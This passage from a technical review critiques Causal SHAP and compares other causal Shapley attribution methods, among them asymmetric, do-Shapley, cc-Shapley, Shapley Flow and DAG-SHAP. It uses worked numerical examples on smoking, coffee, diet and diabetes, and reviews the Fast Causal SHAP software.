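For each feature, Causal SHAP multiplies the effects along every directed path to the outcome and adds up the products. The sum, $W_i$, is meant to be the feature's total effect. In the cardiovascular data of Ng and colleagues, a unit of diet score raises body-mass index by 0.4, a unit of sleep duration raises it by 0.5, and a unit of body-mass index raises risk by 1.5. This gives a $W$ of 0.6 for diet, 0.75 for sleep and 1.5 for body-mass index. Mental health, which depends on body-mass index but does not affect risk, has a $W$ of 0. (These sums are right only if the edges carry direct effects. IDA's total effects would count some paths more than once, as the previous section explained.)

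The causal weight is the feature's share of the summed absolute effects:

$$\gamma_i=\frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}$$

The weights are 0.21 for diet, 0.26 for sleep and 0.53 for body-mass index. The method adds up the paths before taking the absolute value, so opposing paths cancel. A drug that lowers risk by 0.8 through blood pressure and raises it by 0.7 through weight gain has a $W$ of −0.1 and so gets hardly any weight, although neither path is weak.

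The method then multiplies every term of the Shapley formula by the weight:

$$\phi_i^c=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\gamma_i\,\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v_c(S\cup\{i\})-v_c(S)\bigr]$$

Since $\gamma_i$ is the same in every term, $\phi_i^c$ is simply the causal Shapley value times the weight. These products don't add up to the prediction's distance from the average, so a last step rescales them:

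$$\phi_i^n=\phi_i^c\cdot\frac{f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{\sum_j \phi_j^c}$$

The weight is needed to remove all credit from a merely correlated feature, because the value function alone can leave it some. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which uses the name Causal SHAP for causal Shapley values without weights, gives an example. X causes M, M causes Y, and a model predicts M as the average of X and Y. When X and Y are both 1, the prediction is 0.5 above its mean. X gets 0.375 of this and Y gets 0.125, although Y is an effect of M and changing it would not change M. The method of Ng and colleagues would multiply Y's share by 0, and the rescaling would give X the whole 0.5.

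With many features there are too many coalitions to evaluate, so the printed algorithm draws coalitions at random, all with the same probability, and still multiplies each contribution by its Shapley weight. This is correct up to a constant factor, which the rescaling removes, but it is inefficient. With 31 features, as in the irritable bowel data, the empty coalition has a Shapley weight 155 million times that of a coalition of 15. Yet a random draw nearly always produces a coalition of roughly 15, and produces the empty one only about once in two billion draws. The few unusually small or large coalitions drawn therefore dominate the estimate. Many Shapley programs avoid this by drawing random orders for adding the features, which makes each coalition size equally likely.

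Ng and colleagues ran the calculation in parallel on a server processor. It took 366 seconds for the irritable bowel data, which is about one second per patient if the figure covers all 368 patients, or about five if it covers only the 74 in the test set. IDA took 1.56 seconds and PC even less, so the causal steps add almost nothing to the running time.

### What happens to coffee under model B

For the example person, the steps give these numbers:

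| | Smoking | Stress | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley value | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total effect on risk, $W$ | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Causal weight | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Value times weight | 1.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled to 4 points | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The scores correctly show the doctor what to change. Smoking 2 units more than average raises this person's expected risk by 4, and coffee has no effect on it.

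Causal SHAP's scores mislead someone who needs to know how the model behaves. If the coffee entry falls from 19 to 15 and the other two inputs stay the same, model B's output falls by 2. That is half the prediction's distance from the average, yet coffee has a score of zero. The score hides the model's use of coffee from an auditor, whether or not anyone intended it to, and a better graph hides it more completely.

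Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, raises the same objection from practice in one of the few detailed replies to the paper. It explains that insurers use SHAP to turn a complicated model into a table of factors, listing how much each characteristic raises or lowers the price. Colleagues and auditors read the table as a description of what the model charges. A table built from Causal SHAP would not match what the model does when one characteristic changes and the rest stay fixed, so it would fail at its main purpose.

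The blog Burning Cost still suggests two uses for the method if experts draw the graph. An insurer could check whether a feature's large score comes only from correlation. It could also use the method to help argue that postcode has no direct discriminatory effect. The second use is risky because a graph with no path from postcode to claims would give postcode a score of zero even if the model charged some postcodes more.

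The doctor's answer isn't always right either, because the rescaling makes the scores add up to the model's prediction even when that prediction is wrong. For example, suppose a person has a smoking level of 5.1, an average stress level of 5 and a coffee consumption of 17, somewhat above the expected 15.2. Model B predicts 17.1, which is 1.1 above average, and nearly all of that difference comes from coffee. Causal SHAP gives coffee 0, and stress also gets 0 because it is at its average, so smoking gets the full 1.1. The true effect of smoking 0.1 units more than average is 0.2. The other 0.9 is the model's error, which Causal SHAP has moved from coffee to smoking.

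### Three properties and what is left of them

Ng and colleagues conclude that their method preserves key theoretical properties of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee had named three such properties. *Local accuracy* requires the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. *Missingness* requires a score of zero for a feature that is absent from the input. *Consistency* requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes in a way that raises the feature's contribution, or leaves it the same, in every coalition. Lundberg and Lee proved that for a given value function only the Shapley values have all three properties.

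That theorem rules out the claim in its original sense. For model B and the example person, the Shapley values of $v_c$ are 3, 0 and 1, but Causal SHAP uses the same $v_c$ and returns 4, 0 and 0. At least one property must therefore fail or have a different meaning.

When local accuracy holds, it holds only because of the final rescaling, so it is weak evidence for the method. The same step would make almost any list of numbers add up correctly. For example, if the scores had to sum to 4, scores of 1, 1 and 1 would become 1.33 each. The rescaling fails when the weighted scores sum to zero, because the formula then divides by zero.

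This can happen in the smoking example. In the wrong graph that PC is likely to learn from 800 rows, smoking → coffee ← stress — risk, stress is the only feature that can have a path to risk, so its weight is 1. The example person's stress is exactly average and contributes nothing, so the weighted sum is 0, but there are 4 points to divide among the features. In practice, the random draws would give stress a tiny contribution, which the rescaling would inflate to 4. An average stress level would then appear to explain all of a heavy smoker's excess risk. If the undirected edge points from risk to stress instead, no feature has a path to risk, so all the weights are zero and rescaling cannot restore the sum.

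Causal SHAP satisfies missingness only under a new definition. Lundberg and Lee use the term for a feature whose value is absent, whereas Ng and colleagues use it for a feature with no causal path to the outcome. Causal SHAP gives such a feature a score of zero by construction. But the feature may be present in the input and used by the model, as coffee is in model B, so the new property describes the causal graph rather than the input or the model.

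Ng and colleagues prove consistency for the weighted scores before the rescaling, where it is easy to see: a fixed weight times a larger contribution is at least as large as before. They then assert it for the rescaled scores, and there it is false. Suppose two features have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and contribute −1 and 1 in every coalition. The prediction equals the average, so both final scores are 0. Now change the model so that the second feature contributes 2:

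| | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution before the change | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Final score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution after the change | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Final score | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The second feature now contributes more in every coalition, but its score has fallen from 0 to −1. Its weighted score rose from 0.2 to 0.4, as the proof requires. However, the weighted scores sum to a negative number while the prediction is above average, so the rescaling multiplies every weighted score by −2.5.

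With the same numbers, Causal SHAP breaks the rule that the scores for a sum of two games equal the sum of their separate scores. The change amounts to adding a second model in which the features contribute 0 and 1. On its own, that model would have final scores of 0 and 1, and the original model has 0 and 0. Their sum should therefore have 0 and 1, but it has 2 and −1. In their tests on patients, Ng and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of its trees. With ordinary Shapley values, one can explain each tree and average the scores to get the forest's scores. With Causal SHAP, this average can differ from the forest's score.

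### When the signs flip

A negative rescaling factor, like the one in the counterexample, can also reverse the signs of the scores when the model hasn't changed. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −1 and have weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The weighted scores are 0.6 and −0.8, which sum to −0.2. The prediction is 2 above average, so the scores are multiplied by −10 to make them sum to 2. The final scores are −6 and 8, so each feature appears to push the prediction in the opposite direction from its real effect.

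The smoking data contain many such cases, even with the right graph and model A, which is the true equation. For example, a person who smokes 4 units (one below average) and has a stress level of 7 (two above average) gets contributions of −2 from smoking and 2.4 from stress, so the prediction is 0.4 above average. The weights of 0.625 and 0.375 change these contributions to −1.25 and 0.9. Rescaling then changes them to 1.43 and −1.03, which imply that light smoking raises the person's risk and high stress lowers it.

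This happens whenever smoking and stress deviate in opposite directions and the stress deviation is 1.67 to 2.78 times as large as the smoking deviation, as they do for about 6 percent of the population. The scores also become very large near the upper end of that range. At a stress level of 7.7, the same light smoker's prediction is 1.24 above average, and Causal SHAP divides this into 44.3 for smoking and −43.0 for stress. Scores so much larger than the quantity they are supposed to divide are an obvious warning sign, but the earlier scores of 1.43 and −1.03 look normal.

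Checking the sum of the weighted scores before rescaling catches every case. If the sum has the opposite sign from $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the final scores have reversed signs. If the sum is small compared with the individual scores, the sizes of the final scores mean little. Software could report the rescaling factor next to the scores without extra computation.

### Strong causes look stronger

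When all contributions have the same sign, Causal SHAP preserves the signs but still changes the proportions. In model A, for a person with smoking and stress both at 7, the true contributions are 4 and 2.4. Causal SHAP multiplies them by the weights and rescales the results to sum to 6.4 points, which gives 4.71 and 1.69.

The reason is that the effect size enters twice. With independent features and a correct linear model, a feature's contribution is its effect per unit, $\beta_i$, times the distance of its value from the mean. The weight multiplies this by $|\beta_i|$ again, so the final score is proportional to

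$$|\beta_i|\,\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i).$$

Smoking's effect is 1.67 times that of stress, and its score is 2.78 times as large, which is 1.67 squared. The Shapley value had already taken account of the effect size. (The published lung-cancer scores don't show this: smoking has 20.6 times the score of stress there, against 20.8 times in the reference scores. The formula should have widened the gap unless errors in the trained model happened to offset it.)

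Most of the benefit of the weights comes from giving zero to features with no path to the outcome. A filter could do the same by giving a weight of 1 to every feature that has a path and 0 to the rest. Under model B, a person with smoking and stress at 7 and the expected 21 units of coffee has causal Shapley values of 3 for smoking, 1.9 for stress and 1.5 for coffee. The filter gives 3.92 to smoking and 2.48 to stress, close to the true effects of 4 and 2.4, while Causal SHAP gives 4.64 and 1.76. But the filter still rescales the scores, so it can also flip their signs when the removed feature accounts for more than the whole difference from the average.

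The weights also depend on the units of measurement. If a hospital records stress on a scale ten times finer, a patient's 7 becomes 70 and the effect per unit drops from 1.2 to 0.12. The weight of stress then falls from 0.375 to 0.06, although the patient and the predictions haven't changed and the true contributions are still 4 and 2.4.

| Scale for stress | Smoking's score | Stress's score |
|---|---|---|
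| original | 4.71 | 1.69 |
| ten times finer | 6.18 | 0.22 |
| ten times coarser | 1.39 | 5.01 |

Ordinary Shapley values have no such problem, because they measure every contribution in units of the prediction.

Standardising the features before estimating the effects would remove the dependence on units but not the double use of the effect size. Smoking and stress already have the same standard deviation here, so standardising leaves their weights at 0.625 and 0.375 and their scores at 4.71 and 1.69.

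The formula of Ng and colleagues includes no standardisation, and their software doesn't add any. The source code of the first author's Python package, printed in Fast Causal SHAP's *API Reference*, runs regressions on the raw columns and computes weights directly from the effects the user supplies. For IDA, Ng and colleagues cite pcalg, an R package for learning causal structure and estimating effects, which Kalisch, Mächler and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Causal Inference Using Graphical Models with the R Package pcalg*. Its IDA function works from the covariance matrix and returns the effect of a one-unit change. Users therefore have to standardise the data themselves before estimating the effects, or the units will affect which cause appears to matter most.

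### Indirect effects count twice

Causal SHAP also counts each indirect effect twice. The value function already gives diet credit for its influence through body-mass index, because setting diet changes the body-mass index values that the method samples. Bucur describes Ng and colleagues' addition as reweighing Shapley values by causal strength. That strength is the product of the effects along the path, so the weight counts the link from diet to body-mass index again.

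For example, take a model of the cardiovascular data that predicts risk as 1.5 times body-mass index. Suppose a person's diet score is 1 above average, their body-mass index is above average by the expected 0.4, and everything else is average. The prediction is then 0.6 above average, and the causal Shapley values are 0.3 for diet and 0.3 for body-mass index. Causal SHAP weights diet and body-mass index in the ratio 0.6 to 1.5, which changes these values to 0.17 and 0.43.

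If diet affected body-mass index twice as strongly, the person's body-mass index would be 0.8 above average and the prediction 1.2 above. The causal Shapley value of diet would double to 0.6, as it should, but its Causal SHAP score would more than triple, from 0.17 to 0.53. Causal SHAP therefore reduces the scores of weak indirect causes more than their weakness justifies. This matters in medicine, where what a patient can change is often several causal steps from the disease.

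### The published software

The *Fast Causal SHAP* package differs from the paper in ways that can change the scores. According to its documentation, it doesn't run PC or IDA itself. The user supplies a file with the mean effect for each arrow, and separate R scripts show how to produce one. According to the blog Burning Cost, which notes the same limitation, the package also supports only scikit-learn models. The code accepts both classification and regression models, contrary to the blog's guess that it handles only classification.

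Fast Causal SHAP replaces the printed algorithm with a shortcut modelled on SHAP's method for decision trees. It forms coalitions only from the features on a given path to the outcome. Smoking's path to risk contains no other feature, so one comparison replaces the four coalitions in the Shapley formula. The shortcut is much faster with many features, but in general it computes a different quantity, and the paper's theorems do not automatically apply to it.

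The function that calculates $v(S)$ also draws one completed case instead of averaging over $M$ of them, and it stores the result for reuse. For model B, the difference between $v(\{\text{smoking}\})$ and $v(\emptyset)$ should be 4, but with one draw for each, its standard deviation is 5.3. Recalculating the scores for the same patient with the same object reuses the stored values, which can make the scores look stable. To see how much they vary, one has to repeat the calculation several times with a new object each time.

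When the weighted scores sum to exactly zero, the code skips the rescaling without warning. This prevents a crash, but the scores then don't add up to the prediction's distance from the average. If the supplied graph has no path from any feature to the outcome, every patient gets a score of zero for every feature.

Undirected edges cause a further difficulty, because the method can sample causes before effects only in a graph without cycles. If the user's file lists such an edge in both directions, the code deletes the direction with the smaller absolute effect. For two variables A and B linked only by that edge, the effect of A on B is their covariance divided by the variance of A, so the remaining arrow starts at the variable with the smaller variance. Recording body weight in grams instead of kilograms can therefore reverse the arrow. The code also computes the weights from the user's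 original graph, without these deletions, so a feature can get weight from a path that is missing from the graph used for $v(S)$.

Finally, the user has to put the right variable in the outcome column. The usage example for version 0.1.3 of *Fast Causal SHAP* fills it with the model's predicted probabilities. The example for version 0.3.0, which Burning Cost dates to January 2026, uses the recorded outcome. Under model B, using the predicted probabilities would create an arrow from coffee to the outcome with an effect of 0.5. The total effects of smoking, stress and coffee would then be 2, 1.2 and 0.5. The example person's scores would be 3.69, 0 and 0.31, and coffee's score would mislead both the doctor and the auditor.

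## Other ways to put a known graph into an attribution

Causal SHAP turns the graph into a weight, which can flip signs and make the scores depend on units. Other methods use the graph in a different part of the Shapley calculation: the order in which features are added, the value function, or the choice of what receives credit. They all take the graph as given, whether it comes from an expert or from PC.

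Comparing two patients helps to tell these methods apart. The example person drinks exactly as much coffee as we would expect from their smoking and stress. The second patient, from the previous section, smokes 5.1 units, has average stress and drinks 17 units of coffee, 1.8 more than expected.

### Letting causes arrive first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function and change the averaging. Ordinary Shapley values give every order of arrival $\pi$ the same weight. Asymmetric Shapley values let the analyst choose the weights $w(\pi)$, which must sum to 1:

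$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The analyst adds causal knowledge by giving equal weight to all orders in which known causes precede their effects, and no weight to the rest.

In the smoking data, coffee has to come last, which leaves two of the six orders. Smoking adds 4 points to the example person's prediction in both. Coffee adds nothing because its value is already expected from its causes, so the scores are 4 for smoking and 0 for both stress and coffee. The second patient gets 0.2 for smoking, 0 for stress and 0.9 for coffee, because coffee gets credit only for the 1.8 units that its causes do not explain, at half a point per unit.

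Those 0.9 points are model B's error, and a doctor should not read them as a reason to advise drinking less coffee. However, the method attributes them to coffee, whereas Causal SHAP moved them to smoking. An auditor still gets only a weak signal of the model's reliance on coffee. Across the population, coffee's asymmetric score has a standard deviation of 0.5, against 2.3 for its marginal score, so ranking features by the typical size of their scores would understate that reliance.

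The conditional value function does less harm here than earlier. When causes always come first, the known features include all the measured causes of each known feature. If there are also no hidden common causes, observing the known features has the same consequences as setting them. Coffee can no longer act as a clue to an unknown smoking level, which is how it got its 1.95 points under model A.

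Asymmetric Shapley values keep three of the four conditions behind the Shapley formula and drop symmetry, the rule that features with equal contributions get equal scores. Frye and colleagues argue that this rule can be undesirable, for example when one feature completely determines another. The two features then carry the same information, so symmetry splits the credit evenly between them, although we might want to credit only the cause.

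Asymmetric Shapley values can be computed from an incomplete graph. Where PC leaves an edge undirected, the analyst can allow both orders. Diet and body-mass index would then share the credit for a prediction based on body-mass index, and diet would get half of what it would get if we knew that it came first. Like the mean effect in IDA, this is a compromise between the possible graphs and may be wrong for each of them. The method does cope well with the error that PC is likely to make on 800 rows of the smoking data, a missing edge from smoking to risk, because it uses only the order of the features among themselves.

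Frye and colleagues tested the method on census data with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features and imposed no order within the two groups, which keeps one in 495 of the possible orderings. They averaged the scores over the data, so each feature's average measures its share of the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, worth about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Much of what the model learned from marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours was already predictable from sex.

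That result shows how the choice of order changes what the score measures. The ordinary conditional score spreads credit over every feature that carries the information, while the asymmetric score assigns it to the earliest known source. The same researchers also describe a *proximate* version, which uses the opposite order and places effects before their causes. For the example person, it gives coffee 4.06 points, smoking 0.03 and stress −0.09. An analyst who mistakenly treated coffee as the cause of smoking and stress would get the same numbers from the standard version, and the method cannot detect the mistake.

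### An arrow that does nothing

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values are sensitive to causal links of zero strength. Their example is an XOR model, which returns 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. The features are independent, and each is 1 half the time. Knowing only one feature tells us nothing about the output, so the feature added second gets all the credit. When the output is 1, which is 1/2 above its average, averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second changes neither the data nor the model, but it leaves only one order, so the scores become 0 and 1/2.

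The jump happens only if the features interact in the model. Model B is a plain sum, and smoking and stress are independent, so a useless arrow between them would not change its scores. But tree ensembles and neural networks usually contain interactions, and PC sometimes connects unrelated variables by chance. A graph learned from a small sample could therefore shift credit between features that have no influence on each other. Ordinary causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each in the XOR example because they average over all feature orders.

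Even without such errors, the two approaches give different results for chains. In the earlier bike-rental example, causal Shapley values gave season +100 rentals on a 13-degree day in October and −500 on one in December. Asymmetric values double these to +200 and −1,000 because they give season its whole indirect effect instead of half. Temperature gets −400 and +800. Heskes and colleagues cite psychological theories for each approach, one that people may judge causes by imagining several possible scenarios and another that they tend to blame the first event in a sequence. The researchers suggest asymmetric values where there is a clear order in time, and symmetric ones where the graph may be wrong.

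They also point out that an analyst can restrict the orders, replace observation with intervention, or do both. Combining the two matters when a hidden factor links two features. If a genetic predisposition causes both obesity and sleep apnoea, neither feature comes before the other in the causal order, so Frye's version still gives obesity credit for a prediction based on apnoea. With an interventional value function, obesity gets no credit. The software package *shapr* (2025), for R and Python, offers both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, each computed from a partial causal order of the kind described earlier.

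### Giving the credit to arrows

A single number per feature cannot show whether smoking raises the prediction directly or through coffee. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) therefore assigns credit to the arrows of the graph, which is extended to include the model's output. The paper shows that this is the only way to divide the credit that satisfies a version of the Shapley conditions adapted to graphs.

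Model B and the equation for coffee are both linear, so the credit for each arrow is simply the change it transmits. For the example person, the arrows carry these amounts:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| smoking → prediction | 2 |
| smoking → coffee | 2 |
| stress → prediction | 0 |
| stress → coffee | 0 |
| coffee → prediction | 2 |

The arrows into the prediction carry 2 points from smoking, 0 from stress and 2 from coffee. These match the marginal Shapley values, so the auditor can see that the model uses coffee. The arrows out of smoking carry 4 points in total, which matches its asymmetric value. The 2 points on the arrow from coffee to the prediction are the same 2 points that smoking passed to coffee, so adding up all the arrows would count them twice.

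This display answers the auditor's question and shows where coffee's influence comes from. It still describes the model, so the 4 points match smoking's effect on risk only because model B happens to respond correctly to smoking once coffee has adjusted. The method also requires every arrow among the features, whereas asymmetric values require only an order.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises Shapley Flow for treating only features without incoming arrows as original sources of credit. For the second patient, for example, 1.8 units of coffee's deviation from the average of 15 units come from neither smoking nor stress, and no arrow in the table could carry their 0.9 points into coffee. An analyst can avoid the problem by adding the unexplained part of coffee to the graph as a separate source.

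### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, leave the Shapley formula alone and take the model out of the value function:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The outcome $Y$ is the real one, here risk. These *do-Shapley values* divide among the features the difference between expected risk with all features set to the person's values and expected risk with none set. Setting coffee never changes expected risk, so coffee contributes zero to every coalition without needing an extra weight. The example person's scores are 4, 0 and 0.

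Because there is no weight, the other scores keep their proportions. A person with smoking and stress both at 7 gets 4 for smoking and 2.4 for stress, which are the true effects. Causal SHAP gave 4.71 and 1.69, even under a correct model. Recording stress on a finer scale does not change the scores. The second patient gets 0.2 for smoking and 0 for the other two features. Model B's prediction for this patient exceeds the average by 1.1, but the scores add up to only 0.2 because the remaining 0.9 is prediction error, which does not have to be assigned to any feature.

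The drawback of do-Shapley values is that they give no information about the model. Models A and B receive the same scores, and so would a model that predicted risk from coffee alone. Do-Shapley values also depend on the arrows into the outcome, which asymmetric values do not use. With the graph that PC is likely to learn from 800 rows, the example person's scores are all zero, although the model's prediction is 4 points above average. The scores are not rescaled to add up to those 4 points, so the gap is at least visible.

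Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, treat "causal Shapley value" as another name for the same quantity. The two coincide when the model's output equals expected risk under intervention on all the features, as it does for model A. They differ for model B:

| Known features | Causal $v(S)$, model B | do-Shapley $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 16 |
| smoking | 20 | 20 |
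| stress | 16 | 16 |
| coffee | 18 | 16 |
| smoking, stress | 20 | 20 |
| smoking, coffee | 20 | 20 |
| stress, coffee | 18 | 16 |
| all three | 20 | 20 |

Coffee raises the model's output from 16 to 18 but leaves expected risk at 16. The causal Shapley values are therefore 3, 0 and 1, and the do-Shapley values are 4, 0 and 0. Someone who mistook the causal Shapley values for do-Shapley values would tell a patient that coffee had contributed a point of risk.

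### Computing do-Shapley values

Each coalition of features requires a separate causal estimate. In the original approach, an analyst derives a formula for each estimate using only observable quantities, then trains models to estimate the formula's parts. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with salaries. Age affects education and seniority, education affects seniority, and all three affect pay. To find expected pay when we set education, we estimate pay given education and age, then average the result over everyone's age. The conditional rule would instead infer age from education, even though education doesn't affect age. Setting education and seniority together requires a different formula, and 31 features could require more than two billion formulas.

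Parafita and colleagues replace the separate formulas with one learned *structural causal model*, a set of functions that generate each variable from its causes and some noise. They keep the graph fixed and train the functions, which can be neural networks, until the simulated data have the same joint distribution as the real data. To evaluate a coalition, they replace its members' functions with constants, generate new cases and average the outcome. For the smoking data, two linear regressions would be enough, one for coffee and one for risk.

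The learned functions need not match those in nature. If the graph and the joint distribution determine the answer to a causal question (the next section returns to this condition), every model that fits both must give the same answer. This is guaranteed only with unlimited data. In a finite sample, a poor fit for one variable affects the answer to every question that involves it.

The number of coalitions remains a problem, but the graph makes many of them redundant. In the cardiovascular data, diet and sleep affect risk only through body-mass index, and mental health does not affect risk. Once we set body-mass index, setting any of the other three changes nothing. The 16 coalitions of these four features therefore have only five different values: those for the empty set, diet alone, sleep alone, diet with sleep, and any coalition that includes body-mass index. Parafita and colleagues detect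 redundant coalitions and reuse the stored value. They also prove that any variable without a directed path to the outcome gets a score of zero, so the analyst can drop mental health at the start.

Witter and colleagues go further and find the distinct values without going through all the coalitions. They call a coalition *irreducible* if each member has a path to the outcome that avoids the other members. Their algorithm starts from all the features that affect the outcome, here diet, sleep and body-mass index. Only body-mass index has a path to risk that avoids the others, so the algorithm evaluates body-mass index alone, then removes it from the full set, which leaves diet and sleep. Both have such a path, so the algorithm evaluates them together, removes each in turn to evaluate the other alone, and then reaches the empty set. Each of these five sets represents a class of coalitions with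 the same value. A formula gives the total Shapley weight of each class, so the final sum is exact.

For $r$ classes, $d$ features and $e$ arrows, the running time grows in proportion to $r(d+e+T)$, where $T$ is the time needed to evaluate one coalition. The saving depends on $r$, which is about $d$ for a single chain but reaches $2^d$, the total number of coalitions, if every feature affects the outcome directly. On graphs learned from real data sets, $r$ usually fell between these extremes. When there are too many classes to evaluate, the algorithm can sample them without repeats. Witter and colleagues report errors several orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier estimators once the number of evaluations approaches $r$, and exact results up to rounding once it reaches $r$.

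These savings do not apply to causal Shapley values, which is another reason to distinguish the two terms. Each input a model uses has a direct arrow to the model's output, so if the model uses every input, no coalition is redundant. For model B, causal Shapley values need all eight coalitions, while do-Shapley values need only four because coffee can be left out.

### Breakfast, glucose and diabetes

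Both of these value functions look forward, from causes to effects. Much medical prediction runs the other way and infers a disease from its symptoms. Martin and Haufe designed *cc-Shapley* ("causal context Shapley") to handle this case as well. When they score a feature $X_j$, they observe its value but set the features in the context $S$ by intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(S)\bigr]$$

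They then average these differences over all contexts with the usual Shapley weights.

In their main example, a patient has eaten breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Diabetes raises blood glucose, and so do carbohydrates:

$$\text{glucose}=85+0.4\cdot\text{carbohydrates}+40\cdot\text{diabetes}+\text{noise}$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and 15 percent of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they ate. Both carbohydrate intake and diabetes affect glucose, so glucose is a collider between them.

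Take two patients who both have a glucose level of 130. From that number alone, the probability of diabetes is 18 percent. If one of them ate 90 units of carbohydrates, breakfast accounts for the reading and the probability falls to 0.2 percent. If the other ate only 30, it rises to 97 percent. The table compares ordinary Shapley values, based on the expected outcome given the observed features, with the cc-Shapley values:

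| Carbohydrates eaten | Ordinary: carbohydrates | Ordinary: glucose | cc-Shapley: carbohydrates | cc-Shapley: glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 30 | +0.40 | +0.42 | 0 | +0.42 |

The ordinary scores make a large breakfast look protective and a small one dangerous. Breakfast gets all of this credit in the ordering where glucose is added first. cc-Shapley instead treats glucose as set to 130 from outside, for instance by an infusion. The reading then no longer depends on either breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast provides no information about diabetes and contributes zero. Breakfast still helps to interpret the glucose level, because carbohydrates have no incoming arrows and setting them is the same as observing them, but the credit for this now goes to glucose alone.

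As a result, the scores no longer sum to the difference between the predicted probability and the average. For the patient with the large breakfast, the probability is 0.15 below average, but the cc-Shapley values sum to −0.06. Martin and Haufe accept this because treating the feature under study differently from its context removes the bias.

On the same example, do-Shapley values are zero for both features because neither causes diabetes. This is correct but useless for understanding a diagnosis. Causal Shapley values make the problem worse. The model correctly subtracts the effect of carbohydrates from the glucose reading, so intervening on its inputs gives carbohydrates a negative score. For the patient with the large breakfast, that score is about −0.19, twice the ordinary one.

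Asymmetric values get the breakfast example right, with carbohydrates first and glucose second. But Martin and Haufe show that asymmetric values treat chains inconsistently. A feature that affects the disease through an intermediate variable is added first and gets credit for all the information it provides. If the disease affects the feature through an intermediate variable, the feature is added last, when it provides no new information, and gets zero. A late symptom can therefore get no credit even if it would be informative on its own. cc-Shapley always includes the term that evaluates each feature on its own.

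The researchers also tested whether a learned graph could replace a known one. They generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and used LiNGAM to recover each graph, then measured how one feature's coefficient changed when they added a second feature as context. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it shifted the coefficient considerably, while setting its value left the coefficient almost unchanged. The conditions were favourable because the noise was non-Gaussian, as LiNGAM requires, and each system had 30,000 rows of data.

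One test used the protein measurements described earlier and a published graph to predict the level of the protein PKA. Ordinary Shapley values for the protein P38 were negative in many cells with a high level of P38, although the two proteins, taken alone, are not negatively related. The cc-Shapley values stayed closer to this simple association, as the theory predicts. This does not establish that the scores are right, because nobody knows the correct attribution for these cells.

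### Why coffee keeps its credit under cc-Shapley

The collider problem disappears in the earlier example of the clinic that estimates smoking from coffee and stress. For the patient with average coffee consumption and high stress, the stress score changes from the ordinary conditional score of −0.94 to 0, while the coffee score stays at −0.94.

When the target is lung-cancer risk, however, the example person's coffee gets the same 1.95 points as under the conditional rule with model A. Smoking and stress have no incoming arrows, so setting them as context is the same as observing them, and coffee's contributions do not change. Smoking gets its full effect of 4 points, and stress gets 0. The scores sum to 5.95, although the person's expected risk is only 4 points above average, because coffee gets credit for 1.95 points already credited to smoking.

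cc-Shapley only observes the feature it is scoring, so when it scores coffee, the arrow from smoking to coffee stays in the graph and coffee remains associated with risk through smoking. Intervening on the context can remove collider bias but not this confounding. Intervening on coffee too would remove the confounding, but it would also turn the method into do-Shapley, and glucose would no longer get credit as a sign of diabetes.

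Martin and Haufe guarantee a zero only for features that the graph separates from the outcome, and coffee is not one of them. Their method is suited to finding out which measurements are informative and in which direction. But like any measure of association, it can give a nonzero score to a feature that has no effect on the outcome, which is a defect when deciding what to change in a patient's life.

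### Intervening on single arrows

DAG-SHAP, which Sun and colleagues propose in place of Shapley Flow, also works with arrows but gives each feature one score. It changes what a feature passes along one arrow, such as the one from smoking to coffee, and leaves the other arrows alone, whereas an intervention on the feature changes everything downstream of it. DAG-SHAP then averages the resulting changes over the orders of arrows that respect the graph, sampling orders when there are too many to list.

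They ask four things of an attribution:

- *Causality*: the scores reflect what happens to the model's output under intervention, not correlations between features.
- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the prediction's distance from the average.
- *Externality*: a feature can earn credit for acting together with its own effects.
- *Exogeneity*: a feature gets credit only for the part of its value that did not come from other features.

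Under exogeneity, coffee gets 0 for the example person because smoking and stress fully account for how much coffee that person drinks. Smoking gets the 4 points that it contributes along both of its routes. For the second patient, coffee gets 0.9 for the 1.8 units that smoking and stress don't explain. On model B, these requirements therefore give the same scores as asymmetric Shapley values.

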